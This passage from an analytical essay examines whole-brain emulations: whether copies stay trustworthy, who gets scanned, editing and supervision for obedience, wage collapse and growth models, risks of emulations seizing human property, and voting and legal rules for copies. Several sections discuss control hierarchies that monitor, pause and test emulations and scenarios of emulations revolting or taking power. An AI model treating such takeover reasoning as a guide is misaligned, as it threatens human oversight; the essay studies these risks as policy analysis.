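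Slow changes would also be expensive to detect. A project running an emulation at five times human speed would need two years to observe ten years of its experience. At the memo's central rent estimate of $40,000 an hour, that would cost about $700 million for one emulation. The first owners would probably settle for a shorter test.

### Living fast and alone

An exact copy of a person could still change because of the conditions it lived in. If it ran five times faster than a human brain, it would experience a one-hour meeting with a biological colleague as five hours, and a weekend when the laboratory was closed as ten days. It could slow down to talk to people, but its owner would lose the extra working hours.

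An emulation's obvious companions would be other emulations. A few dozen might be enough, since humans lived in small bands for most of their history. But hardware would be so expensive at first that the earliest emulations might spend a long time alone. Loneliness should become less of a problem as hardware gets cheaper.

Falling costs would not close the gap in speed between emulations and biological humans. After ten calendar years, an emulation running at five times human speed would have lived for fifty. Her husband and old friends would have aged by ten years, and she would have spent most of her life since the scan with other emulations or alone. This matters for Hanson's argument against a revolt, which relied on emulations living among everyone else. Emulations could share a city and a legal system with biological humans and still spend most of their lives apart from them. A government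 could reduce the problem by paying some emulations to run at human speed, though employers would presumably prefer the fast ones.

### Who gets scanned first

A society of emulations would descend from the first people scanned, who would not be a random sample. Scanning kills the volunteer, at least temporarily, and early attempts may well fail, so volunteers would tend to be unusually tolerant of risk, close to death already, or devoted to a cause. A project could avoid the deaths by scanning people whose brains had been preserved after they died, but people who arrange for preservation are not typical either.

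Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, looked for signs that brain emulation appeals to the wrong people. They gave 1,007 English-speaking adults a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one, his body falls limp, and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants then answered nine questions about whether he had acted rightly. Those who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative kind of self-interest, approved slightly more. The correlation was 0.18, so Machiavellianism accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval.

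This is weak evidence about volunteers. The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy, which did not hold up when they revised their statistical model, and they tried Machiavellianism afterwards. They also asked people to judge somebody else's upload, and a person could approve of it without wanting to be next. Still, a small correlation can matter when a project selects from the extreme. Suppose that willingness to be scanned has the same correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism, that both follow a bell curve, and that the project takes the keenest 1% of people. The average volunteer would then be

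0.18 × 2.67 ≈ 0.48

standard deviations above the population average, because the keenest 1% are on average 2.67 standard deviations above it in willingness. The share of extremely Machiavellian people, those more than two standard deviations above average, would rise from about 2% to about 6%. That would be a worse population than the present one, but ordinary institutions could probably manage it.

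Whoever pays for the emulations could have a much larger effect by choosing whom to scan. A company would want people who work hard and rarely complain, an army would want soldiers who follow orders, and a billionaire might pay to scan himself. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that callous and manipulative people often rise to power. They may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, partly because they want power more than others do. Screening them out is difficult. Many dictators persuaded their followers that they were selfless, and most tests are interviews or questionnaires, in which a clever person can lie.

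Emulations would make better tests possible. Shulman describes giving copies exhaustive psychological tests, putting them in staged situations, and observing their software directly. Testers could offer an emulation a bribe, restore her from a state saved before the offer, and then try a different bribe. She would have no memory of the first offer and could not easily tell which one was real. This comes close to the cheat-proof test that Althaus and Baumann want. But the testing can only begin after the scan, and the testers decide what counts as passing. Shulman hopes that careful selection and testing would make early emulations benevolent, but a dictator could use the same tests to find people who would never disobey him.

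### Editing for obedience

An owner who could not find a sufficiently obedient person to emulate might try to make an emulation more obedient by altering it. Emulations are much easier to experiment on than living brains. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* gives the example of adding neurons to one area of the cortex, or making the neurons there more or less excitable, to see what happens. Bostrom expects that developers could also give emulations the digital equivalent of mood-altering drugs, with more control than doctors have now, because software can reach every part of an emulated brain directly.

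Engineers who don't understand how a brain produces its motives could still change them by trial and error, so their ignorance would give human motives only limited protection. Shulman imagines testing different training methods or software changes on thousands or millions of copies of one person, keeping the copies that perform best and deleting the rest. He expects most software changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill.

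Moral objections to such experiments would slow some projects, but Bostrom points out that this could give the lead to less scrupulous teams and countries. The objections could also lead researchers to make emulations much more capable before anyone has properly tested what the emulations want.

Close supervision could produce obedience without any editing. Bostrom describes a hierarchy with one police emulation for every two workers, one special police emulation for every two police, and so on upwards. Supervisors could record everything their subordinates did, pause them, restore them to an earlier state, and test them with fake invitations to join a conspiracy. For each worker, the number of supervisors would be

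1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

The whole setup would therefore at most double the computing bill. Bostrom suggests using volunteers who lived in comfort and could leave at any time, but an owner who wanted only control could omit those features.

Obedient emulations threaten institutions even when they are otherwise harmless, because governments and courts rely on subordinates who sometimes refuse orders. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Fraud often comes to light because an accountant reports it. If none of an owner's staff can refuse orders, only the owner's motives matter. Laws against editing and coercing emulations would help if governments could enforce them inside private data centres.

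### Human motives in unusual hands

Even if a project avoided all of these problems and made exact, unedited copies of decent people, Bostrom's other objection, that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, would still apply. Choosing exceptionally virtuous people would help less than it seems to, because their good record comes from ordinary life and may not predict what they would do in a completely strange setting, with greater intelligence and a chance to take over the world. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on AI and ethics, adds that uploads would not be aligned with humans or even with one another, because humans are not aligned with other humans.

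The writer Wei Dai raised a similar worry in an online exchange about a plan to upload people to prevent human extinction from AI. The plan's proposer wanted to choose the first few batches for their philosophical competence, so that they wouldn't make a mistaken idea permanent. Dai feared what people might do with the resources of whole stars or galaxies, and asked why the first uploads would upload anybody else once they held power. Dai thought careful selection was acceptable in some circumstances, but still found it frightening. Power might corrupt the chosen people, or they might think hard about their values and conclude that selfishness was correct. Selection would also cause political trouble. For example, philosophical competence goes along with atheism, so many religious people would object to the candidates.

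The proposer answered that governing an emulation society well could prevent the worst outcomes, but he admitted that humanity's record is mixed, with factory farms as well as laws against animal cruelty. He added that if he were uploaded, he would try to upload many others and would not seek sole power. He may well have been sincere, but people usually make such promises before they have the power, and a plan that depends on a few people keeping them loses most of the protection that institutions provide.

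The memo argues that emulations may not be more trustworthy than AI. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and they will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing the model. Predictable behaviour may also be easier to build into a machine than to get by copying a brain. This is a good argument against emulating a few trusted people to supervise a dangerous project. It is weaker against the claim about institutions, which requires emulations to be about as trustworthy as the citizens states already govern, not more trustworthy than the best AI.

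That is also the best reply to Bostrom and Dai. Elections, audits and separate courts exist because people are selfish and power tempts them, so a society that needed virtuous citizens would have failed long ago. According to *Superintelligence 22*, another part of the study guide, Hanson favours designing good institutions rather than worrying about the values of future minds. He also found a practical obstacle when he asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want. Most chose weak, short-lived ones with low status, and said that he should lose all human privileges if he became a robot. An emulation without property or legal standing would have little to gain from obeying the law, even if her motives were human.

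The reply works better when the emulations are of different people. Suppose nine officials must vote on whether to help a leader seize power illegally, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five agree is about 1 in 30,000. If all nine are copies of one person and think alike, it is 1 in 20. The first figure is too low because real officials influence one another, and the second may be too high because copies with different experiences might disagree. But the gap is large, and it comes entirely from differences between the officials, since each is equally likely to agree in both cases.

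Ordinary human motives are probably good enough if the emulations are faithful copies and power is spread among many different people. Both conditions would be hardest to meet at the beginning, when a single project might have scanned only a few people and nobody would have watched an emulation long enough to know how it changes.

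## Wages, property and the livelihood of biological humans

Emulations with ordinary human motives would still want jobs, and they could do most jobs for much less than a biological human needs to live on. Hanson worked out the consequences in writings from his 1994 essay to his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*. He studied a lightly regulated economy, partly because supply and demand are easiest to analyse there and partly to see what would happen if nobody stepped in. His forecast therefore covers the problem governments would face in much more detail than how they would respond.

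### How copying lowers wages

Hanson begins with an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her husband and her job, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. When contract lawyers are well paid, the copy could start in debt, borrowing the price of its hardware and repaying the loan from its wages.

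She would keep accepting such offers until pay had fallen to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Most lawyers might refuse to work for that income, but a few willing ones would be enough to bring wages down, as long as there were too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Wages would fall in other trades too, because lenders would also pay for copies to learn jobs that no emulation had done before. Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early emulations would lack good bodies.

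In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson described the wage that results. As a formula, it is

*w* = *r* + *T*/*N* + *m*.

Here *w* is what one copy earns over its career, *r* is the cost of renting and running its hardware for that time, *T* is the cost of training one emulation for the job, and *N* is the number of copies made after training. *m* is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the same kind of job. If training costs $1 million and the trained emulation has a million copies, training adds only $1 to each copy's wage. With enough competition, *w* falls almost to *r*, which is the subsistence wage for an emulation.

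Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, also derives the yearly cost of the hardware:

yearly cost = (*I* + *d*) × *P*.

*P* is the price of enough hardware to run one emulation, *I* is the interest rate, and *d* is the rate at which hardware prices fall. The owner has to earn back both the interest on the purchase and the loss in resale value. (The formula leaves out electricity and wear.) If the hardware costs $50,000, interest is 5%, and prices halve every two years, so that *d* is about 35%, the yearly cost is 0.40 × $50,000 = $20,000. It falls to $10,000 after two years and $625 after ten. A biological human who does the same work equally well can't charge more than the emulation does, which by then is less than $2 a day.

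Recent economic work on AI reaches a similar result. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages there converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work, meaning what the hardware could earn in its best other use. This carries over directly to emulations, and suggests that human wages could stay fairly high as long as hardware was scarce. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would greatly raise growth and shrink labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on natural resources. For example, if a shortage of energy or materials stopped hardware from getting cheaper, the wage Hanson predicts would stop falling too. But the same shortage could make food and heating more expensive, so people might not be better off.

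Humans might also keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. Hanson expects human servants to become status symbols among the rich. In one version of his model, the weight of human labour in production falls from 25% to 5% instead of to zero, and total output doubles every 27 months. Wages would start at a fifth of their old level and rise with output, so people would need something else to live on for the about five and a half years that wages would take to recover.

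Governments that track average pay might get little warning that wages are about to collapse. In Hanson's models, machines make human workers more productive at first, so pay can rise for a long time before it falls. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, compares human jobs to land above a rising sea of automation. Emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, so most jobs would sit at nearly the same height and flood almost at once. In another of his examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years.

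### How fast the economy would grow

Once wages no longer supported them, biological humans would have to live on what they owned or on what others gave them. Both would depend on how fast the economy grew. Factories can already make machines quickly, and with emulations the supply of workers could grow just as fast.

Hanson's formal model shows how much this could matter. If everything grows steadily, the growth rate of total output is

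*g* = (*a* + λ*p* + κ*d*) ÷ (1 − β − κ).

The general level of technology improves by *a* = 1% a year, the human population grows by *p* = 1.5%, and computer prices fall by *d* = 35%. The Greek letters measure how strongly output responds to human labour (λ), computers (κ) and other capital such as factories (β = 0.5). Before machines can replace people, λ is 0.25 and κ is 0.02. Afterwards computers do the work that people did, so λ drops to zero and κ rises to 0.27:

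before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 4.3% a year,

after: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 45% a year.

Output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Hanson calls these estimates conservative because faster growth does not speed up technology in the model. But the model assumes that new hardware appears instantly and never wears out, so actual growth could be slower.

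*The Age of Em* has a far higher figure, with the economy doubling every month. Hanson argues for it partly from history. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and doubles about every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and the shift to industry about 60-fold. He concludes that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a slower range of about three weeks to three months. His other argument is that some 3D printers can already print half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

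The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim" in his review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, from zoning rules to shortages of key resources, and that any crucial task emulations did badly would have to wait for slow biological humans. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He added that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might soon dominate the world, so someone would have a strong reason to try. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that faster change runs into more bottlenecks, so monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of them.

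Caplan's argument is the stronger one here. A handful of historical transitions can't show that the next one will be equally large, and a printer still needs somebody to supply its materials, power and floor space. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* supports him with the point that, under automation, growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Still, his estimate that growth would be at most twice today's rate is also largely intuition. It seems possible that the economy could double every year or two if emulations can do nearly all work, including building data centres and power stations.

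### Living on savings

Suppose output does double every month. After a year it would have grown 2¹² = 4,096-fold, and someone who began with $10,000 in a fund that kept pace would have about $41 million. If her fund doubled only every two months, perhaps because the best emulation companies never sold shares to the public, it would grow 2⁶ = 64-fold, to $640,000. She would be far richer, but her share of the world's wealth would have fallen to 64 ÷ 4,096, or one sixty-fourth, of what it had been.

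Whether the lost share matters depends on what she wants to buy. Manufactured goods would probably be cheap, so she could buy many more of them. But if land prices rose as fast as output, her savings would buy only a sixty-fourth as much land as before. Hanson expects most humans to live outside emulation cities because rents there would be too high. That works as long as emulations leave enough affordable land and energy outside their cities.

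In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), Hanson said that people would not need much initial wealth, because their investments would double along with the economy. How much they would need depends on the growth rate. If savings double every *D* months and living costs stay the same, a person can live on them indefinitely after saving

1 ÷ (2^(1/*D*) − 1)

months of spending.

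| Savings double every | Savings needed to live on them indefinitely |
|---|---|
| Month (*The Age of Em*) | 1 month of spending |
| 18 months (Hanson's formal model) | About 2 years |
| 8 years (twice today's growth rate) | About 11½ years |
| 16 years (today's growth rate) | About 23 years |

Many households in rich countries could invest a month of spending, far fewer have two years' worth invested, and only the wealthy have eleven. So if Caplan is right to doubt that growth would be so fast, and wages still collapse, biological humans would be worse off. The worst case for them would be that emulations were cheap enough to take their jobs but bottlenecks kept the economy from growing much faster.

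*Superintelligence 18*, from the study guide to Bostrom's book, describes his picture of this kind of future, in which most humans are idle and barely live on savings or state subsidies. The guide itself is more hopeful, arguing that biological humans would do quite well if they held some investments, kept most of their property from being stolen or cleverly taken, and did not have too many children. The risk of failing to meet these conditions seemed fairly small to its author, but the risk to property needs a closer look.

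### Would owners keep their property?

Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that biological humans would become the retirees of the new economy. Workers today could kill all retirees and take their savings, but they don't, partly because this would threaten the laws and financial system that everybody else relies on.

Working emulations would need courts too, to enforce their employment contracts and protect their savings. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that a typical emulation would have to retire after about a century of experience, and it would then depend on those savings. If a parliament cancelled biological humans' shares because those humans no longer did anything useful, retired emulations would have reason to fear that their own savings were next. That would give them a selfish motive to defend human shareholders.

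The argument works only if emulations own things themselves. Hanson warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily, because he thought this would make a revolt more likely. On AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib made a related argument that letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people would make them less likely to attack humanity. Emulations with property and legal rights would similarly have something to lose in a war.

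Past treatment of rich groups with little power is less encouraging. Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290 and took their houses and the debts owed to them. Philip IV did much the same in France in 1306, and the next year he arrested the Templars, a religious order that had become rich partly through banking. In 1972, Idi Amin expelled most of Uganda's Asian minority and gave many of their businesses to his supporters, despite the severe damage to Uganda's economy.

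These rulers could rob one group without making everyone else's property worthless, because it was clear who the victims were. English landowners, for example, went on suing one another in the royal courts after 1290. Biological humans would be at least as easy to single out, since no emulation could be mistaken for one. A government could also take property without violence. After the Second World War, Japan's government made landlords sell their land to tenants at fixed prices, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless.

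Retirees also have protections that biological humans might lack. They vote, many workers are their children, and most workers expect to retire one day. *The Age of Em* acknowledges that emulations would not expect to become human. The first emulations would remember having bodies and have living biological relatives, but these ties would weaken over time.

The risk of emulations taking human property would also change over time. At first, biological humans would own nearly everything, but they would also run the police, the army and the power stations. Much later, their share of the world's wealth might be so small that dividing it among trillions of emulations would give each one almost nothing. The risk would be greatest in between, when emulations did most of the work, including guarding the data centres, and biological humans still owned a large share of the economy.

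Caplan's main objection is that fast minds would pass through so much history in so little time. He supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. If generations pass quickly enough, the chance per calendar year comes to about 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. Hanson's typical emulation has a speed-up of 1,000, so with 25-year generations there would be 40 a year. The result depends heavily on speed:

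| Speed-up | Generations per calendar year | Chance of seizure in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 18% | 87% |

Hanson answered that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that the era he described would last only a year or two. Caplan reasonably replied that this did not address the calculation. But the calculation's 0.5% is a guess, and seizing property may depend partly on things that happen at ordinary speed, such as building robots or moving troops. The 2026 memo's hardware estimates also suggest that emulations would run well below 100 times human speed, at least at first. At those speeds, property might be reasonably safe for a few decades, which is far longer than Hanson's era but shorter than a human life.

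Caplan doubts that emulations would rebel, because he expects their makers to choose docile people to copy. But docile emulations would still seize property if their owner told them to.

### People with little to invest

Secure property rights don't help people who own nothing. Hanson told io9 that humans without assets might or might not get charity from other humans. He thought emulations might mainly offer them a chance to become emulations too, which would not appeal to anyone who wanted to stay alive in their own body.

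Caplan summed up the view he shared with Hanson as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who expected growing abundance, and Thomas Malthus thought population growth would keep most people poor. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* pointed out that the slogan should distinguish owners of capital from workers, rather than people from robots. Capital would receive plenty and labour bare subsistence, much as Karl Marx predicted, so biological humans would do well only if they owned capital. Dourado, in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, accepts Hanson's basic economics and also concludes that anyone who owns no capital would live at subsistence. Biological humans without capital would fare even worse, because wages would cover only the upkeep of an emulation, which doesn't need food.

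The poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth, and much of that is homes, small plots of land and animals. A farmer can't easily sell livestock to buy shares in a foreign data centre. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, and emulations would make that less valuable.

In 1994, Hanson suggested that people could insure themselves by selling part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. This could work if they sold early, because few investors would pay much for a fifth of a young accountant's lifetime earnings after news of a successful mouse emulation. Hanson also expected that many people would fail to diversify and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake. He noted that tax rules already encourage families to put most of their savings into one house.

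### Remedies and borders

Fast growth would make it much cheaper to support everyone. Suppose governments wanted to give every biological human today's average income, and the human population stayed the same. If output doubled every month, this would take about 0.02% of world output after a year. With a doubling time of 18 months, it would take 10% after five years, well within what governments already collect. If growth were only twice today's rate, it would take 65% after five years. No government has raised that much in peacetime without controlling most of the economy.

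Taxes on hardware are probably the most practical way to raise the money. Early emulations would each need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so governments could find them. These taxes could raise revenue but could hardly restore human wages, because raising the yearly cost of an emulation from $625 back to $20,000 would require a tax rate of 3,100%. Hanson favoured a tax on copies, but admitted that if people counted each copy separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Emulations who could vote would surely oppose it. A tax on the owners of land and data centres would be easier to defend.

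Companies could respond by moving emulations to a country with lower taxes, which takes only a fast enough data connection. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum rate. They could also tax what their residents earn from emulation companies abroad, if other countries shared ownership records. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax for large multinational companies, so a similar agreement on emulations is possible. But in 2025 the G7, a group of large rich economies, agreed to exempt American companies from the tax's main rules. A similar exemption would undermine an emulation tax if the exempted country had most of the data centres.

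Public ownership of shares depends less on tax treaties, because a fund can own part of a foreign company without help from that country's tax office, though it still relies on foreign courts to protect its shares. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio at 18, with temporary limits on selling it so that nobody could spend it all at once. Norway already has a public fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. A fund has to buy before prices rise, however, and the companies have to be for sale. If a few private firms owned the emulations, governments might have to demand shares in return for permits and power connections.

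A basic income would need strict rules about who counts as a person. If every copy qualified, an emulation could copy itself a thousand times and collect a thousand payments. *Superintelligence 17* describes the general problem that a population with a shared pool of support tends to grow until it runs short of resources. Governments could pay only biological humans, but that might anger emulations who remembered qualifying. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggested giving each family of copies one basic income and making the family pay for its own growth. Others asked when a copy that had changed a great deal could leave and claim its own income, and who would have enough power to enforce the system. Countries would also need a shared register to stop the same family from claiming in several places.

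Limits on copying would protect wages directly, but they would need the most cooperation. Hanson argued that a country with high minimum wages for emulations would lose business to its rivals, and that firms would evade the law with hidden copies. He thought only worldwide and draconian enforcement could keep wages up. His view seems too pessimistic about the early years, when an emulation would fill a large part of a data centre and be hard to hide. It becomes more plausible as hardware gets cheaper, but a limit that held for ten years could still give governments time to build up public funds.

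Even if these policies worked in the countries with data centres, people elsewhere would have no claim on the money. Hanson expects the first emulation economies to grow in a few places with friendly rules, and emulations there could work remotely for customers anywhere. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an emulation in Texas that paid no tax in the Philippines. Her government could tax local firms that bought the emulation's services, but if the customers were American, the government would depend on foreign aid.

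Rich donor countries now give about 0.3% of their national income in aid. The rest of the world earns roughly two thirds as much as these donors do. For aid at 0.3% to replace all of those earnings, the donors' economies would have to grow about 220-fold, or nearly eight doublings. That would take about eight months at the growth rate in *The Age of Em*, about 12 years in Hanson's formal model, and more than 60 years at twice today's growth rate.

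## Votes, law and the control of copies

Publicly owned shares and taxes on hardware would protect biological humans only while those humans could influence the governments that control the money. In a democracy, that influence comes mainly from voting, and copying emulations could leave an ordinary vote with almost no effect.

### Assumptions that copying breaks

Legislators wrote existing law for people who have one body each and reproduce slowly. A name and a date of birth identify such a person for life, so banks can tell who owes them money and election officials can tell who has already voted. If a 50-year-old emulated engineer copies herself, two people have her name, mortgage and memories. A day later, the copy could be counted as either 50 years old or one day old.

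In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) describes a "Copy or Vote Paradox". A self-aware machine claims the right to copy itself, citing *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right. The copies then ask to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually to vote. Granting both rights would overwhelm the system of government, but it is unclear which one the machine should lose. Calo doubted that machines would ever think like people, but the puzzle is harder for an emulation, because she had both rights before her scan.

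Copies could distort politics even if they couldn't vote. The United States allots seats in the House of Representatives by counting residents, including those who can't vote. If 100 million emulations in Texan data centres counted as residents, Texas would have about 130 of the 435 seats instead of 38, and its biological voters would choose who fills them. Slave states gained seats in a similar way before the Civil War.

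If copies can vote, the problem is much worse. Suppose a country has 100 million voters, one of whom is an emulation, and she makes 100 million copies of herself. The electorate doubles, and her share of it, including her copies, is

100,000,001 ÷ 200,000,000,

or just over half. They have two more votes than everybody else put together.

A hardware shortage would not reliably prevent this, because each copy needs to exist only long enough to vote. If that takes five minutes of experience, a data centre running 1,000 emulations at a time, at five times human speed, could run 100 million copies in about ten weeks. At $50 per experienced hour, this would cost about $420 million, a small fraction of the roughly $15 billion that campaigns spent on American federal elections in 2024. Smaller contests would be much cheaper to win. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency,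 by 537 votes.

### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, governments must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. The table shows how many votes different people would have under several possible rules.

| Rule | A biological human | One emulation at human speed | 1,000 copies of one person at five times human speed |
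|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every mind | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| No vote for emulations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One vote per original person | 1 | 1 | 1 between them |
| Votes weighted by running time | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Votes weighted by hardware used | 0 | 1 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| One vote for every licensed mind | 1 | 1 if licensed | As many as have licences |

Denying emulations the vote would be easy to enforce at a polling station, but it would exclude people who had voted all their adult lives until they were scanned. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers the principle that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A machine with a very different mind might have different claims, but the paper acknowledges that this reason for unequal treatment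 doesn't apply to emulations. A state could say that it favours its own community, as states now favour citizens over foreigners. However, emulations who worked as its administrators and advisers would belong to that community too.

Emulations without votes could also influence politics by donating to parties, running campaigns and advising ministers. Still, a country can last when most of its workers can't vote, as in Qatar, where citizens are roughly an eighth of the population and foreigners do most of the work. But Qatar can deport a foreign worker who makes trouble and hire another, while a government could not so easily switch off the emulations who ran its power stations.

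Allowing only one vote per original person removes the electoral reward for copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share her voting power with them. In the example above, the emulation and her 100 million copies would have one vote between them. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute started an online discussion of the problem, *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world*. One commenter there pointed out that if copies begin with the same opinions as the original person, and the total number of votes stays fixed, election results change only when somebody changes their mind.

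Copies who have grown apart lose most from this rule. A copy who has spent 50 years in a different city, with different friends and politics, might still have a thousandth of a vote. The rule also gives people a reason to hide whom they were copied from, perhaps by altering a copy until she no longer matches the original's records. Officials would therefore need a register of scans, which would be feasible at first because scanning is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Making a new voter would require scanning a different human brain, which is much harder than copying a file.

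Another suggestion in the discussion was to make copies wait to vote until they had diverged from the original, as children wait until they are 18. The waiting period would have to be in calendar time, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience 18 years in less than a week. A test of divergence would be worse than a fixed wait, because copies could be coached to pass it, and a government that decided how differently new voters had to think would be close to choosing the election result.

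One argument for weighting votes by running time is that faster people have more at stake, since someone who runs at ten times human speed experiences 40 years under a government that lasts four. The rule also removes the advantage of splitting into copies, because two copies at half speed have the same weight as one at full speed. *The Age of Em* considers speed-weighted voting feasible, though it would need intrusive monitoring. But speed costs money, so the rule gives more votes to the rich, and it would let emulations heavily outvote biological humans as soon as fast emulations became common. Owners could also run copies that did nothing except accumulate voting time.

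Hardware would be easier to measure as a basis for votes, since inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters. But this would revive the old property qualification, and biological humans wouldn't qualify unless their investments counted. An owner could also buy idle chips before an election to gain votes. The City of London is a partial modern precedent, because firms there appoint voters for local elections according to how many people work for them. If emulated staff counted, a firm could appoint more voters by renting enough computing power to run more staff.

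Governments could limit copying itself by requiring licences. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They argue that governments would surely restrict this, perhaps with a quota of permits or by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If such limits would be fair for humans who could reproduce that fast, they may be fair for emulations too.

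It is hard to decide how to treat an unlicensed copy. She has done nothing wrong, but giving her full rights rewards the person who made her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that illegal copies might have less political power, to reduce the incentive to make them. One participant in the online discussion proposed the harsher deterrent of transferring the offender's property and rights to the illegal copy. Another replied that an emulation who copies herself has no reason to care more about the original than about the copy. And if she made 100 copies before anyone stopped her, each would get a hundredth of her property, which might be too little to live on.

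One vote per original person seems the best of these rules. It protects biological humans without excluding anyone entirely, and it relies on the most visible step in making an emulation. This would be a large reform of electoral law, but comparable to past extensions of the vote. A more basic problem is that emulations might do almost all the work but have very few votes. Another commenter saw elections as a way to find out who would win a civil war without fighting one. On that view, a result that ignored most of the people who could fight would be hard to enforce.

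### Who may run, pause, edit or delete a copy

An emulation is both a file, which its owner may stop, change or erase, and a person, whom nobody may treat that way. Until legislators settled the matter, judges would have to choose between precedents about property and precedents about people. Idaho and Utah have recently barred AI from legal personhood, and judges might read those laws as covering emulations and wrongly treat them as property. If the company hosting an emulation then went bankrupt, its creditors might try to sell her along with the servers.

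The obvious reform is to give each emulation these rights over herself, so that nobody may copy, run, edit or delete her without her agreement. A right not to be paused is harder to grant, because somebody would have to keep paying for her computer even if she lost her job. The law could let a host pause her but not erase her. By the 2026 memo's lowest estimate, an emulation needs 10,000 chips, which hold about 800 terabytes. Hard disks to store that much would cost perhaps $20,000, about as much as running her for an hour would cost at first.

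Agreement is also complicated when one person becomes two. Suppose a lawyer agrees in the morning that a copy of her will work on one case and be deleted at six o'clock. *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations would see this as choosing not to remember part of their lives, rather than as death. But at half past five, the copy may see it differently. Courts do not enforce contracts to sell oneself into slavery, and they might refuse to enforce this one. A reasonable compromise would let the copy choose storage instead of deletion, so that the decision is at least reversible.

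Debts and crimes need similar rules. If copies didn't inherit debts, a borrower could move her life into a copy and leave the original bankrupt. If every copy separately owed the full amount, a lender could collect the same debt a thousand times. Making the copies jointly responsible for one debt avoids both problems, and *The Age of Em* expects all the copies of one person to become a unit of finance and legal liability. With crimes, the date of copying matters. A copy made after a murder remembers committing it, and if she went free, murderers could escape by copying themselves and deleting the original. A copy made the day before is innocent, but *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, suggests using such archived copies to infer what somebody knew and intended just before an event.

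Bostrom and Shulman defend shared responsibility between copies by noting that the law already holds a person responsible for what she did decades ago, and that two recent copies may be more alike than she and her younger self. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises their list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were updating a declaration of human rights without noticing that its basic concepts will not survive. This warning is fair for AI with very unfamiliar motives but weaker for emulations, who would still want many of the things that human rights protect. Even so, lawyers would have to redefine what counts as an individual.

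If the law did not recognise copies as people, they could easily become slave labour. An unrecognised copy couldn't sue, resign or call the police, and her owner could restore her from an earlier state whenever she rebelled. Bostrom and Shulman therefore write that software piracy could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They also doubt that requiring consent would protect copies well enough, since one unusually compliant person could agree to be copied until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass.

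*The Age of Em* argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery. The profit from owning a worker, instead of hiring her, is roughly

what a free worker would charge − what it costs to run her.

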